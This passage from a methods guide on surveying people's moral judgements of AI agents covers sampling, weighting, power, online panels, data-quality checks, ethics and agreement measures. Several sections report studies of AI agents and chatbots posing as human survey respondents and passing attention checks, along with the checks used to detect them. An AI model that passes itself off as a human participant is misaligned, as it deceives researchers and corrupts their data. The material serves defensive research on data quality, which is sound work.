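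There is less evidence about moral judgements of machines. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports that six online experiments and a large laboratory experiment, with American and Danish participants, supported the same conclusions. For the location study, an online quota sample is probably good enough to learn whether the companion's objection matters. The exact size of the effect is less certain, and a researcher who needs it should repeat the experiment on a second panel.

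Differences between countries are harder to ignore. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine held across cultural groups but varied in strength. Carroll and colleagues found that the principles people valued most depended on both country and application. Comparing countries requires the same kind of sample in each, which Komatsu and colleagues did not have in their study of Japan and the United States.

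Within a country, personal characteristics seem to have a limited effect on people's judgments. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, women rated all seven values assessed in context as more important than men did, but age and familiarity with machine learning predicted none of those ratings. Together, the recorded characteristics, the scenario and the type of sample explained between 7 and 15 percent of the variation, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar demographics.

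### Weighting

If a sample has too many people of one kind, the researcher can give each of their answers less weight. In this invented example, 200 people say whether it was acceptable for the assistant to share the student's location with her friends, and too many of them are young.

| Age | Respondents | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 160 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 70% |
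| 40 or over | 40 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 40% |

A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Without weights, acceptance is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 percent. With weights, it is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent.

The correction costs precision, because half of the result now depends on 40 people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give about the same precision:

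(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 200² / (160 × 0.625² + 40 × 2.5²) = 128.

The weighted estimate of 55 percent has a margin of error of about 8.6 points, compared with 6.9 for 200 people in the right proportions. In an experiment, weighting may add this error without improving the estimate. If an objection lowers acceptance by 20 points in both age groups, the effect is 20 points with or without weights. Reporting both the weighted and unweighted results lets readers see whether the weights changed the conclusion.

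Simple weighting breaks down when there are many characteristics. Six age bands, two sexes, five levels of education and 12 regions make 720 combinations, or cells, and 200 respondents would leave most of them empty. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) deals with this in two steps, which *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) explains for state-level election estimates. First, a statistical model predicts the answer for every cell. If a cell contains two people who both accept the sharing, the model doesn't put acceptance there at 100 percent. It pulls the estimate towards what it expects from people of similar age, education and region, and it pulls harder when a cell has fewer respondents. Second, the researcher averages the predictions according to the number of people in each cell of the population:

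estimate = Σ NⱼPⱼ / Σ Nⱼ,

where Pⱼ is the predicted acceptance in cell j and Nⱼ the number of people in it.

A census supplies these numbers for the general public, but it doesn't count users of location-sharing apps by age and education. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) explains that researchers must estimate unknown population cell sizes. In *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) warn that MRP also gives biased estimates if the model misses a pattern in the data. They reduced the bias by building known structure into the model. Neighbouring age bands, for instance, usually resemble each other more than distant ones do.

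Neither method can correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents within the same cell. In the example, the 40 older respondents had all joined an online platform. If half of older people would never join one, and only 20 percent of that half would accept the sharing, the true figure would be 30 percent for older people and 50 percent for the population, but the weighted survey would still give 55. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) describes this kind of failure in Pew's data, where answers from some subgroups of the quota samples stayed highly biased after weighting. Langer Research (2026), a polling firm, cites eight studies in which adjustments did not consistently make such samples more accurate.

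Weighting also requires population figures, which don't exist for some characteristics. A researcher could measure how attentive respondents are and how many similar experiments they have done, both of which mattered in *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, but nobody knows how these are distributed among the public. Weighting also magnifies some careless answers. One from a respondent with a weight of 2.5 distorts the estimate four times as much as one from a respondent with a weight of 0.625. Very large weights are a sign that the sample has too few people from some groups, and the remedy is to recruit more of them.

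### How many people to ask

The number of respondents depends on the smallest difference that would matter. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of that size if it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. Suppose half of the people accept the sharing when the companion objects, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 60 percent when he doesn't. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, each group needs

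n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)²,

or about 385 independent answers. Detecting 55 percent against 50 would take about 1,560 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

These answers needn't come from 385 different people, as each respondent can judge several scenarios. But someone who accepts one case of sharing is more likely to accept the next, so eight answers from one person carry less information than eight from different people. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. With m scenarios per person and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the number of answers has to grow by the design effect:

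D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each person judges eight scenarios and the correlation is 0.2, D is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The study then needs 385 × 2.4 = 924 answers per group, or about 116 people.

Each added scenario reduces the required sample by less than the one before. The study would need 154 people per group if each person judged four scenarios, and 90 if each judged 24. At this correlation, no number of scenarios could bring the figure below 77. The correlation is a guess until a pilot provides an estimate. If it turned out to be 0.4, eight scenarios would require 183 people per group.

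A researcher who treated all answers as independent would recruit only 49 people per group, since 49 people giving 8 answers each provide 392 answers. The study's true power, its chance of detecting the effect, would then be about 45 percent.

The calculation assumes that each respondent reads only scenarios with an objection or only scenarios without one. If everyone instead judged four of each (a within-subject design), about 77 people in total could replace the two groups of 116, but only if the objection affects everyone about equally and reading both versions doesn't change the answers.

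Exclusions raise the number of people a researcher must recruit. Jakesch and colleagues lost 31 percent of their census-matched sample, and at that rate the researcher would have to recruit about 167 people per group to keep 116. Variation among the scenarios also raises the number, because 116 people per group are enough only for a conclusion about the eight scenarios in the study.

### Small subgroups

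People who have been stalked may judge location sharing very differently from everyone else. If they make up 5 percent of the population (an invented figure), even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 will include only about 50 of them, so the margin of error for their acceptance rate will be 14 points either way.

Researchers can get more precise results for a small subgroup by oversampling it, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population. A sample with 300 people who have been stalked and 700 others would reduce the subgroup's margin of error to under 6 points. For results about the whole population, the researcher weights the 300 back down to their 5 percent share. This reduces the effective sample for those results from 1,000 to about 770, which widens the overall margin only from 3.1 to 3.5 points. Finding the 300 is harder, because the researcher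 would have to put a short screening question to about 6,000 people.

Experiments need even more participants from the subgroup. Detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent, with one answer per person, takes 385 subgroup members in each condition, or 770 in total. Without oversampling, the study would need a general sample of 15,400 people to include that many.

When Coppock and colleagues compared effects between subgroups, they had to combine all non-white respondents into one category because finer divisions left too little data. They note that oversampling rare populations would have let them detect smaller differences. When a study without oversampling reports that a minority reacted no differently from the majority, readers should check how many members of the minority it included.

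## Recruiting respondents and checking their answers

To recruit people online, a researcher gives a platform the survey link, the payment, and the conditions for taking part, such as living in the United States. The platform offers the survey to people who meet the conditions. They fill it in, the researcher approves their answers, and the platform pays them. A few hundred people can finish a short survey this way within a day. But the researcher can't see who gave the answers, or whether a program did.

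### The end of Amazon Mechanical Turk

For years, many researchers recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that opened in 2005. Amazon posted a notice on 25 August 2026 that it would close the platform, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026). Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that it closed permanently on 30 September.

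Researchers can no longer repeat the older Mechanical Turk studies with the same pool of people. Repeating one on Prolific, a rival platform, changes both the pool and the year. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson found a framing effect three times as large on Prolific as on Mechanical Turk, so a different result wouldn't show that the original was wrong. Researchers who planned to question the same workers again can't reach them through Mechanical Turk. Amazon will keep transaction histories available until 28 January 2027, so researchers have a few months to save their payment records.

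An older study's date helps show which problems could have affected its data. Chatbots that write fluent answers reached the public in late 2022, so they can't have affected the experiments that Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz published in 2021. Careless and dishonest respondents were on the platform long before then and could have affected the results.

### Direct panels, hybrid networks and marketplaces

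A direct panel recruits its own members and keeps their accounts for years, so it can check identities and notice unusual account activity. A marketplace sends the survey to many outside suppliers, and the researcher may never learn where a respondent came from. A hybrid network uses both its own panel and outside suppliers.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) compared direct panels, hybrid networks and marketplaces in a preregistered study, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting data. They recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms under 13 conditions, an average of 400 per condition. An automated check for AI agents flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1 percent or less on every other platform. On nearly all of the seven measures of answer quality, direct panels did better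 than hybrid networks, which did better than marketplaces. These differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using AI for help.

Direct panels charge more per response but were the cheapest per response that met the researchers' quality standards. In a hypothetical case, a direct panel charges $3 per response and 90 percent are usable, while a marketplace charges $2 and 50 percent are usable. A usable response then costs $3.33 from the panel and $4 from the marketplace.

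These findings benefit Prolific, which runs a direct panel. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the check, that two of the authors work there, and that a third used to advise the company. The remaining authors said that Prolific had not paid them. An older comparison, *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch, another direct panel, were more likely to pass attention checks than people on Mechanical Turk, people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, or undergraduates. This gives some reason to believe the ranking, but less reason to trust the exact flag rates.

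### Careless and dishonest people

A typical attention check asks respondents to choose "disagree" for a particular item. Failing one doesn't show that the respondent is a bot. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that people had given less than 3 percent of the responses in a Mechanical Turk sample, and blamed bots for the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts the objections of the researcher Justin Sulik, who said they had used raw data, counted people who never finished, and treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot. He also thought they had paid too little for a long and boring task. He expects 5 to 10 percent of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

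Some people also lie to get paid. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data. They showed these respondents pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal, and 96 percent gave the Indian name. The researchers then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found that they were real people, many of whom spoke little English. They also found social media posts in which people traded worker accounts. CloudResearch sells protection against such fraud, but the video interviews are strong evidence that it happens.

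These respondents answered "yes" more often than "no", perhaps to qualify for more surveys. This can ruin a study of a rare group. Suppose the location study screens 1,000 people to find those who have been stalked. If 5 percent of people have been stalked and 5 percent of respondents say yes to everything (both figures are invented), about 48 of the 950 honest respondents would say they had been stalked, and so would the other 50. About half of the resulting group would be people who say yes to everything. A better screening survey asks about many experiences without revealing which one matters, and includes an impossible one, such as using an app that doesn't exist.

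### People who use a language model to answer

Survey respondents may use a chatbot to translate, fix their grammar or write a complete answer, and the researcher usually can't tell which. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for chatbot use in a survey about privacy and drones that 250 Americans took in July and August 2025. They suspected respondents of using a language model if they had copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. In the five-minute version, they flagged 8 percent of respondents on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

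Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. They also found that 40.8 percent of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of these respondents may have worked together, so the 83.7 percent figure probably doesn't reflect 49 independent decisions.

The answers suspected of being written with AI were longer than the others (a median of 31 words versus 12), covered more themes and resembled one another more closely. When asked how drone operators should treat their data, 11.1 percent of suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6 percent of the other respondents. Suspected users were also more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules. The chatbots Xu and Malkin tried could answer a comprehension question that only 67.4 percent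 of suspected users passed, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. Perhaps these users relied on AI for the written answers and rushed through the rest.

However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone else came from Prolific. The differences may therefore reflect the two platforms as much as AI use. Either way, including these respondents would make the public look more relaxed about privacy than it is.

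Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that AI help makes respondents' answers more alike and so hides real disagreement. This would be a serious problem for the location study if the researcher used the respondents' reasons to build a varied population of simulated people.

### How common automated respondents are

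An automated respondent is a program that completes the whole survey. Simple bots have done this badly for decades, but a program that uses a language model can do it well. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested one that passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that researchers can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

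Westwood's result shows what a program can do but does not measure how many such programs take part in surveys. Westwood and Frederick (2026) have since claimed to have evidence that AI contamination is "real and substantial". In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) answer that this work mixes up three things: a person using AI for help, a program completing a survey someone gives it, and a program that holds a panel account and takes surveys by itself. The last is much harder because panels check identities and track accounts over time. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, and that Westwood and Frederick reported their flag rate without publishing their questionnaire or methods, and apparently without first applying the usual safeguards.

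Rothschild has advised Prolific, and Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, works there. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply. Westwood responds with a similar complaint about openness, saying that nobody outside Prolific can verify its study because the company hasn't let outside researchers examine its check.

Another team found higher rates. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests that separated known humans from three AI agents, and reported that between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed them on seven platforms. The studies measured different things, so their figures can't simply be compared:

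| Study | What the researchers counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses that an automated check flagged as AI agents | 11–16% | 1% or less on each |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed tests for AI agents | About 40% | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using AI for an open answer | 83.7% | 8% on Prolific |

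The flagged responses on Mechanical Turk looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of modern AI. According to Retraction Watch, they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that Gordon's team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures.

Researchers can also see signs of automation that aren't there. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, based on patterns in response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept that, as a critic showed, those patterns were not enough to establish this, but they maintain that bots can complete such experiments.

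The evidence so far suggests that automated respondents can appear on any platform but are uncommon on the better panels. That could change within months, so a study should report its own checks instead of relying on a platform's past record.

### What a check with no false alarms can show

Before their main study, Gordon and colleagues tried their check on 124 surveys completed by people, and it flagged none of them. This doesn't mean that the check never makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags a proportion p of genuine people, the chance that it flags none of 124 is (1 − p)¹²⁴. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives

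p = 1 − 0.05^(1/124) = 0.024.

A check that wrongly flags 2.4 percent of genuine respondents would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in the pilot. The pilot can therefore rule out higher false-alarm rates with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 2.4 percent, the check would wrongly flag about ten of 400 genuine respondents, so flagging four of 400 (1 percent) doesn't necessarily mean that any were automated.

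The main study narrows the range somewhat. The check flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses outside Mechanical Turk. All of those flags could be mistakes, but the false-alarm rate on those platforms still can't be much above 1 percent. On Mechanical Turk, the check flagged 64 of 400 people (16 percent), far more than false alarms could plausibly explain.

The check also caught all 125 surveys completed by AI in the pilot, 25 from each of five tools. This is good evidence that it detects those tools, but a program built to avoid the check might get past it every time, so a low flag rate can't rule out AI respondents that the check misses.

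Zhang and colleagues measured their false-alarm rate directly, and it was also 2.4 percent. If their tests caught every agent, the 6 percent failure rate on Prolific would mean that about 3.7 percent of respondents there were agents. But they measured the false-alarm rate with people who took part in person. People at home may be more distracted and fail more often, which would make the true share of agents lower.

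### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and comprehension checks | Find people who aren't reading | Careful people sometimes fail, and AI agents can pass |
| Asking people not to use AI, and asking later whether they did | Sets expectations, and some agents stop or identify themselves | Puts AI on respondents' minds |
| Recording copying and pasting | Finds many answers taken from a chatbot | Intrudes on privacy, and flags people who write in another program |
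| Blocking pasting | Makes a chatbot less convenient | Annoys honest people, and careless ones may type nonsense |
| Hidden text that software reads | Catches some agents and chatbot answers | Newer agents may ignore it, and screen readers may read it to blind people |
| Bot-protection services | Keep out simple bots | Some people give up, and some services raise data-protection problems |
| Software that detects AI writing | May suggest which long answers to inspect | Unreliable for short answers, and may lead to false accusations |
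| Video calls or supervised sessions | Give the best evidence that a person is answering | Need staff, reduce privacy and limit the sample |

The evidence for several of these is thin. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of 50 who weren't asked. That difference could easily be due to chance.

They tested blocked pasting only on Mechanical Turk. The suspected rate of AI use was lower, at least 27.5 percent, but 29.4 percent of the respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking may work better on a platform where more people are willing to write their own answers. For now, Xu and Malkin recommend letting people paste and recording when they do.

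Simple requests did affect some commercial AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of them to complete the drone survey, for a total of 270 attempts. Google's agent refused every time. Anthropic's completed some of the ordinary surveys but refused all 30 times that the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's completed seven of 30 when given the same request. Agents that finished the survey nearly always reported that they were AI. These requests take almost no effort to add, so they are worth including, although a program designed to deceive will ignore them.

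Different safeguards can flag different participants. Rilla and colleagues hid an irrelevant word in a survey, and 16 participants repeated it in their answers. Only two of them had a suspicious score from a bot-protection service. Either the two checks detected different behaviour or at least one was often wrong.

Rilla and colleagues also describe "spillover", in which people change their behaviour because they expect AI to be involved. This could be a particular problem for studies of software agents, because someone who has just read a stern warning about AI cheating may judge the phone assistant more harshly. The location study could ask people to answer "in your own words, without help from other people or software", and leave the question about AI use until the end.

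### Why exclusion rules come first

Removing every flagged response can discard more people than machines. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 respondents are automated, and that a check flags all 10 but also flags 2.4 percent of the 990 genuine people. The check then flags 34 respondents, and 24 of them are genuine. With six independent checks that each wrongly flag 2.4 percent of people, excluding anyone who fails at least one would remove about 14 percent of the genuine respondents.

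Researchers should choose the exclusion rules before they see the results, because different rules can produce different findings. Suppose the companion's objection lowers acceptance by 4 points among all respondents, by 7 points without those who failed one attention check, and by 5 points without those who answered quickly (invented figures). A researcher who expects an effect may sincerely decide that the attention-check rule is the most sensible. If there is no effect, four independent analyses have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result, compared with 5 percent for a single analysis. Analyses of nearly the same respondents aren't independent, so the chance would be lower than 19 percent, but choosing among them would still raise it above 5 percent.

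For the location study, the plan could say that the researcher will exclude:

- anyone who fails two of three attention checks
- all but the first response from the same account
- anyone who admits to having had AI answer the rating questions

People who seem to have pasted only their written reasons are a harder case, since their ratings may be their own. The researcher could plan to keep their ratings and leave out their reasons, then repeat the analysis without these people. The researcher should also state in the plan whether they will recruit replacements and when they will stop recruiting.

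Researchers should run attention checks before randomly assigning people to a version of the scenario, to avoid the uneven exclusions that may have affected Bigman and Gray's experiment. Questions about the scenario have to come after assignment, so researchers should report how many people they excluded from each group.

Many researchers register such plans on the Open Science Framework, an online service for sharing research. Lee (2026) warns in *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects* that this service is changing too. Existing files will remain accessible, but researchers who manage current work on it need to consider alternatives.

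### When respondents are research subjects

Universities usually require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, to review research on people. Under US federal rules, human subjects include living people about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them. A crowd worker who says how much blame a software agent deserves is therefore a research subject, because the answer is information about the worker's own opinion, whereas checking whether a written summary matches the agent's action log provides information about the log.

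Scoring an agent's outputs can fall between labelling work and research on human subjects. An annotator who marks whether a message contains a home address is doing a labelling job. If the annotator also says whether sending the address was wrong, and the researcher compares the answers of women and men, the study is about the annotators as well. People paid as workers can still be research subjects. Asking the ethics committee is safer than deciding alone, because the researcher has an interest in avoiding the paperwork. Companies often have no legal duty to get an ethics review, but their respondents face the same risks.

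Many anonymous surveys of adults qualify as "exempt", so most of the federal requirements don't apply to them, but universities still want to know about certain changes. Before Mechanical Turk closed, Purdue University (2026) told researchers with exempt studies that they could move to Prolific without filing a modification unless the move changed the procedures, participants, consent, pay or data collection. Adding keystroke recording because of worries about AI would change the data collection.

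### Consent and pay

Before starting, respondents should learn roughly what the study is about, how long it takes, what it pays, what it records and that they may stop. Xu and Malkin told people that the study would record their internet addresses, mouse movements and everything they typed. The consent form can mention checks for automated answers without explaining how the checks work.

People who depend on crowdwork for income may not feel free to refuse it. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to the platform as a full-time job after a serious illness. She writes that the work was typically underpaid, that only a few institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines, and that she had "no meaningful choice" about accepting it.

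A fair rate depends on how long the survey actually takes. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a survey they expected to last five minutes, or $15 an hour. But the median time among people they didn't suspect of using AI was 372 seconds, which works out to about $12 an hour. A pilot would reveal such a gap, and the researcher could also pay a bonus afterwards. At $15 an hour, a 12-minute location survey costs $3 per person, or $696 for 232 people, before the platform's fees. Better pay may also encourage people to answer more carefully, though it gives dishonest people more reason to apply.

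Excluding someone's answers doesn't justify withholding their pay. Many surveys accept only people with a high approval rate; Xu and Malkin required more than 98 percent. A worker who has completed 100 tasks would no longer meet that standard after two rejections. A researcher who rejects someone's work by mistake takes away their payment and makes it harder for them to find other work. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI.

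### Distress and deception

A scenario in which an assistant reveals someone's location may frighten a respondent who has been stalked, even if most respondents find it trivial. If the scenarios include stalking, the study description on the platform should mention it so that people can decline before they start. Respondents also need a way to skip a scenario or stop without losing their pay, and the last page of the survey can list sources of help. If many people leave after reading the warning, the remaining sample may be less sensitive to the issue, so the researcher should report how many left.

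Most studies of this kind need no deception, because respondents know they are judging an invented story. Deception becomes an issue when a researcher wants respondents to believe that an agent is real, though a person may be secretly typing its messages or a script may be producing them. Telling respondents beforehand that a person is typing would defeat the purpose of a study on how people react to a machine's conduct. If the researcher only wants to know whether people find the conduct acceptable, a scenario labelled as invented is usually enough.

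The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers should explain the deception as early as they can, preferably at the end of the session, and let people withdraw their data. Telling respondents that an assistant has just sent their real location to their friends would be hard to defend, because researchers could ask them to imagine the same event instead.

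Deception also affects later studies, because the same people take many surveys, and someone who has learned that the last "AI agent" was a person may doubt that the next one is software. Researchers who use deception should ask respondents at the end, before revealing the truth, what they thought they were dealing with.

### Keeping moral opinions private

Answers about right and wrong can reveal a person's religion, politics or past. European data protection law gives extra protection to information that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Even without a name, a platform's account number can connect a person's answers from different surveys, and the platform knows whose account it is. Researchers can store the account numbers needed for payment in a separate file and delete IP addresses once they have checked for duplicates.

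Free-text answers can identify a respondent even after the researcher removes her account number. Someone who knows her might recognize her from a sentence like "My ex-husband used an app like this to find me at my sister's house in March." Keystroke records can reveal even more, because they may contain sentences that she typed and then deleted. If the researcher only needs to know whether people pasted text, the survey can count the pastes without saving every keystroke.

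A simulated agent modelled on one respondent may need that person's age, region, values and answers together, and a few such details can identify someone in a small town. The researcher should therefore state in the consent form whether they will build simulated people from individual profiles and whether they will share those profiles with others. If someone agrees only to the survey, the researcher can use their answers in group totals and leave their profile out of the simulation.

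## Analysing the judgements

Researchers should look at the distribution of the answers before calculating an average, because a lukewarm population and a divided one can have the same average. In the invented example below, 400 people in each population rate the sharing with friends from 1 to 7, and both averages are exactly 4.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
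| Lukewarm population | 0 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Divided population | 180 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 180 |

The standard deviation indicates that the judgements are more spread out in the second row (2.9) than in the first (0.9), but a bar chart is better because it shows the two peaks.

An average effect can hide the same kind of split. If the companion's objection lowers the average rating by one point, everyone may have lowered their rating by one point, or a third of people may have lowered it by three and the rest not at all. When each respondent has judged both versions, the researcher can plot the individual changes to see which happened.

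### How much people disagree

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average difference between two ratings of the same scenario. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average difference between any two ratings in the data. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if everyone agrees about every scenario, and 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance. The documentation of the software package *krippendorffsalpha* describes a version for ratings that squares each difference, so a gap of 4 points counts as 16.

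In this invented example, four respondents judge four scenarios.

| Scenario | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 | Respondent 3 | Respondent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with no one | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Shares with everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares with friends, restaurant | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Shares with friends, clinic | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The respondents agree completely on the first two scenarios. In each of the other two, four of the six possible pairs of respondents differ by 4 points, which gives an average squared difference of 10.67. Dₒ, the average across all four scenarios, is therefore 5.33. Dₑ, the average squared difference over all 120 pairs of ratings in the table, is 13.87, so alpha is 1 − 5.33/13.87, or 0.62.

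Without the first two scenarios, alpha would be −0.17, although nobody's opinion about sharing with friends would have changed. Easy cases raise alpha, so the alphas of two studies are comparable only if their scenarios are about equally contentious. Alpha also doesn't depend on who gave which rating. If respondents 1 and 3 had given the two 6s at the clinic, alpha would still be 0.62, but the respondents would no longer divide into two who accept sharing with friends and two who don't.

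Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can be low even when people nearly always give the same answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 altered texts to see whether the intended feature had changed. One answered "yes" every time and the other 98 times, so they agreed on 98 percent of the texts, but alpha was −0.01, no better than chance. Researchers should report the percentage of agreement and the share of each answer alongside alpha.

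*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the conventional agreement thresholds, which are above 0.667 for tentative conclusions and above 0.80 for strong ones. These make sense for labelling tasks, such as marking whether a message contains a home address, because disagreement there usually means that someone made a mistake. But two people may disagree on a moral question even though both read the scenario carefully and answered sincerely. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) draws on theories of value pluralism to argue that disagreement about morally ambiguous cases can reflect legitimate differences in values.

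Low agreement doesn't prevent a precise estimate of the average, either. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average over k people is roughly

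kα / (1 + (k − 1)α),

which comes to 0.97 for 123 people. Another 123 people from the same population would probably rank the conversations in almost the same order, while still disagreeing about most of them. That is a finding about the population.

Some disagreement is just noise, and researchers need evidence to distinguish it from real differences of opinion. Two signs of real differences are that the same respondents take the same side in scenario after scenario, and that disagreement follows group lines. *GRASP* (2023) offers a framework for testing whether disagreement follows group lines, and applies it to safety ratings from raters spread about evenly over 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found that demographics were only weakly related to the safety ratings it analysed, but this is little evidence that the disagreement was noise, because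 people of the same age and ethnicity can hold different values.

Researchers can also hide disagreement by offering fewer answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* compared an automated classifier of moral verdicts with human annotators, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.35 and 0.45 with five categories but between 0.79 and 0.90 with two. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) chose a four-point scale for its annotators after a five-point scale produced lower agreement (alpha = 0.58). This was reasonable because the annotators were experts labelling uncertainty, but doing the same with the public's moral opinions would remove disagreement that is part of the result.

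### A model for ratings

A mixed model estimates the effect of a factor while allowing for lasting differences between respondents and between scenarios. To compare judgements of the assistant with judgements of a human secretary, the model would be

yᵢⱼ = μ + βA + rᵢ + sⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where yᵢⱼ is respondent i's rating of scenario j.

- μ is the baseline, the average rating when the actor is human.
- β is the effect of the actor. A is 1 for the assistant and 0 for the human, so β enters only when the assistant acts.
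- rᵢ, the respondent term, is how much more lenient or stern this person is than average.
- sⱼ, the scenario term, is how much more or less acceptable this scenario is than average, whoever acts in it.
- εᵢⱼ, the error, is whatever remains, including a slip of the mouse or this person's particular dislike of clinics.

Suppose the baseline is 4.5 and the assistant loses 0.3 points for being software. A lenient respondent adds 0.8, and the clinic subtracts 1.2. The model then predicts 3.8, and if the respondent answers 4, the error is 0.2.

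The model pulls each respondent's estimated term towards the average, as in multilevel regression with poststratification, and most strongly for those who have rated few scenarios. Leaving out the respondent term wrongly counts eight answers from one person as eight independent answers.

Leaving out the scenario term can be worse. Imagine a study with four stories about assistants and four different stories about secretaries. Some stories are simply more offensive than others, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between them. There are 600 respondents, who each rate all eight, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.2. The assistants' stories average half a point lower. (All the numbers are invented.)

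| Model | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without the scenario term | 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| With the scenario term | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

Without the term, the model treats 4,800 ratings as 4,800 pieces of evidence about actors. But the study has only eight stories, and two sets of four will often differ by half a point by chance. Even if the actor made no difference, a study analysed this way would still produce a statistically significant effect about 86 percent of the time. With 6,000 respondents the figure would exceed 95 percent, because a larger sample measures the chance difference between the stories more precisely.

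Only adding more scenarios solves this problem. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents over 2.5 million ratings of chatbot safety but acknowledges that the number of conversations rated, 1,340, "could be considered small".

The location study avoids the crudest form of the mistake because it uses the same 24 texts for both actors and changes only who acts, so differences between the texts cancel out. The effect of changing the actor may still vary between scenarios, and the researcher can add a term for that. In the earlier hypothetical case, a companion's request lowered acceptability by 2, 1 and 0.3 points in three settings. The average is 1.1 points, but the 95 percent interval for the average effect across scenarios in general runs from about −1.0 to 3.2, even if the study measured each effect perfectly.

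### Ratings as ordered answers

The model above treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model assumes only that the answers have an order. It supposes that each respondent has some underlying degree of approval, v, and that cut-off points divide this into the seven answers. In a common version, the chance of a rating of k or lower is

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(v − tₖ)),

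where tₖ is the cut-off between k and k + 1. The researcher estimates the cut-offs from the data, and the respondent and scenario terms become part of v.

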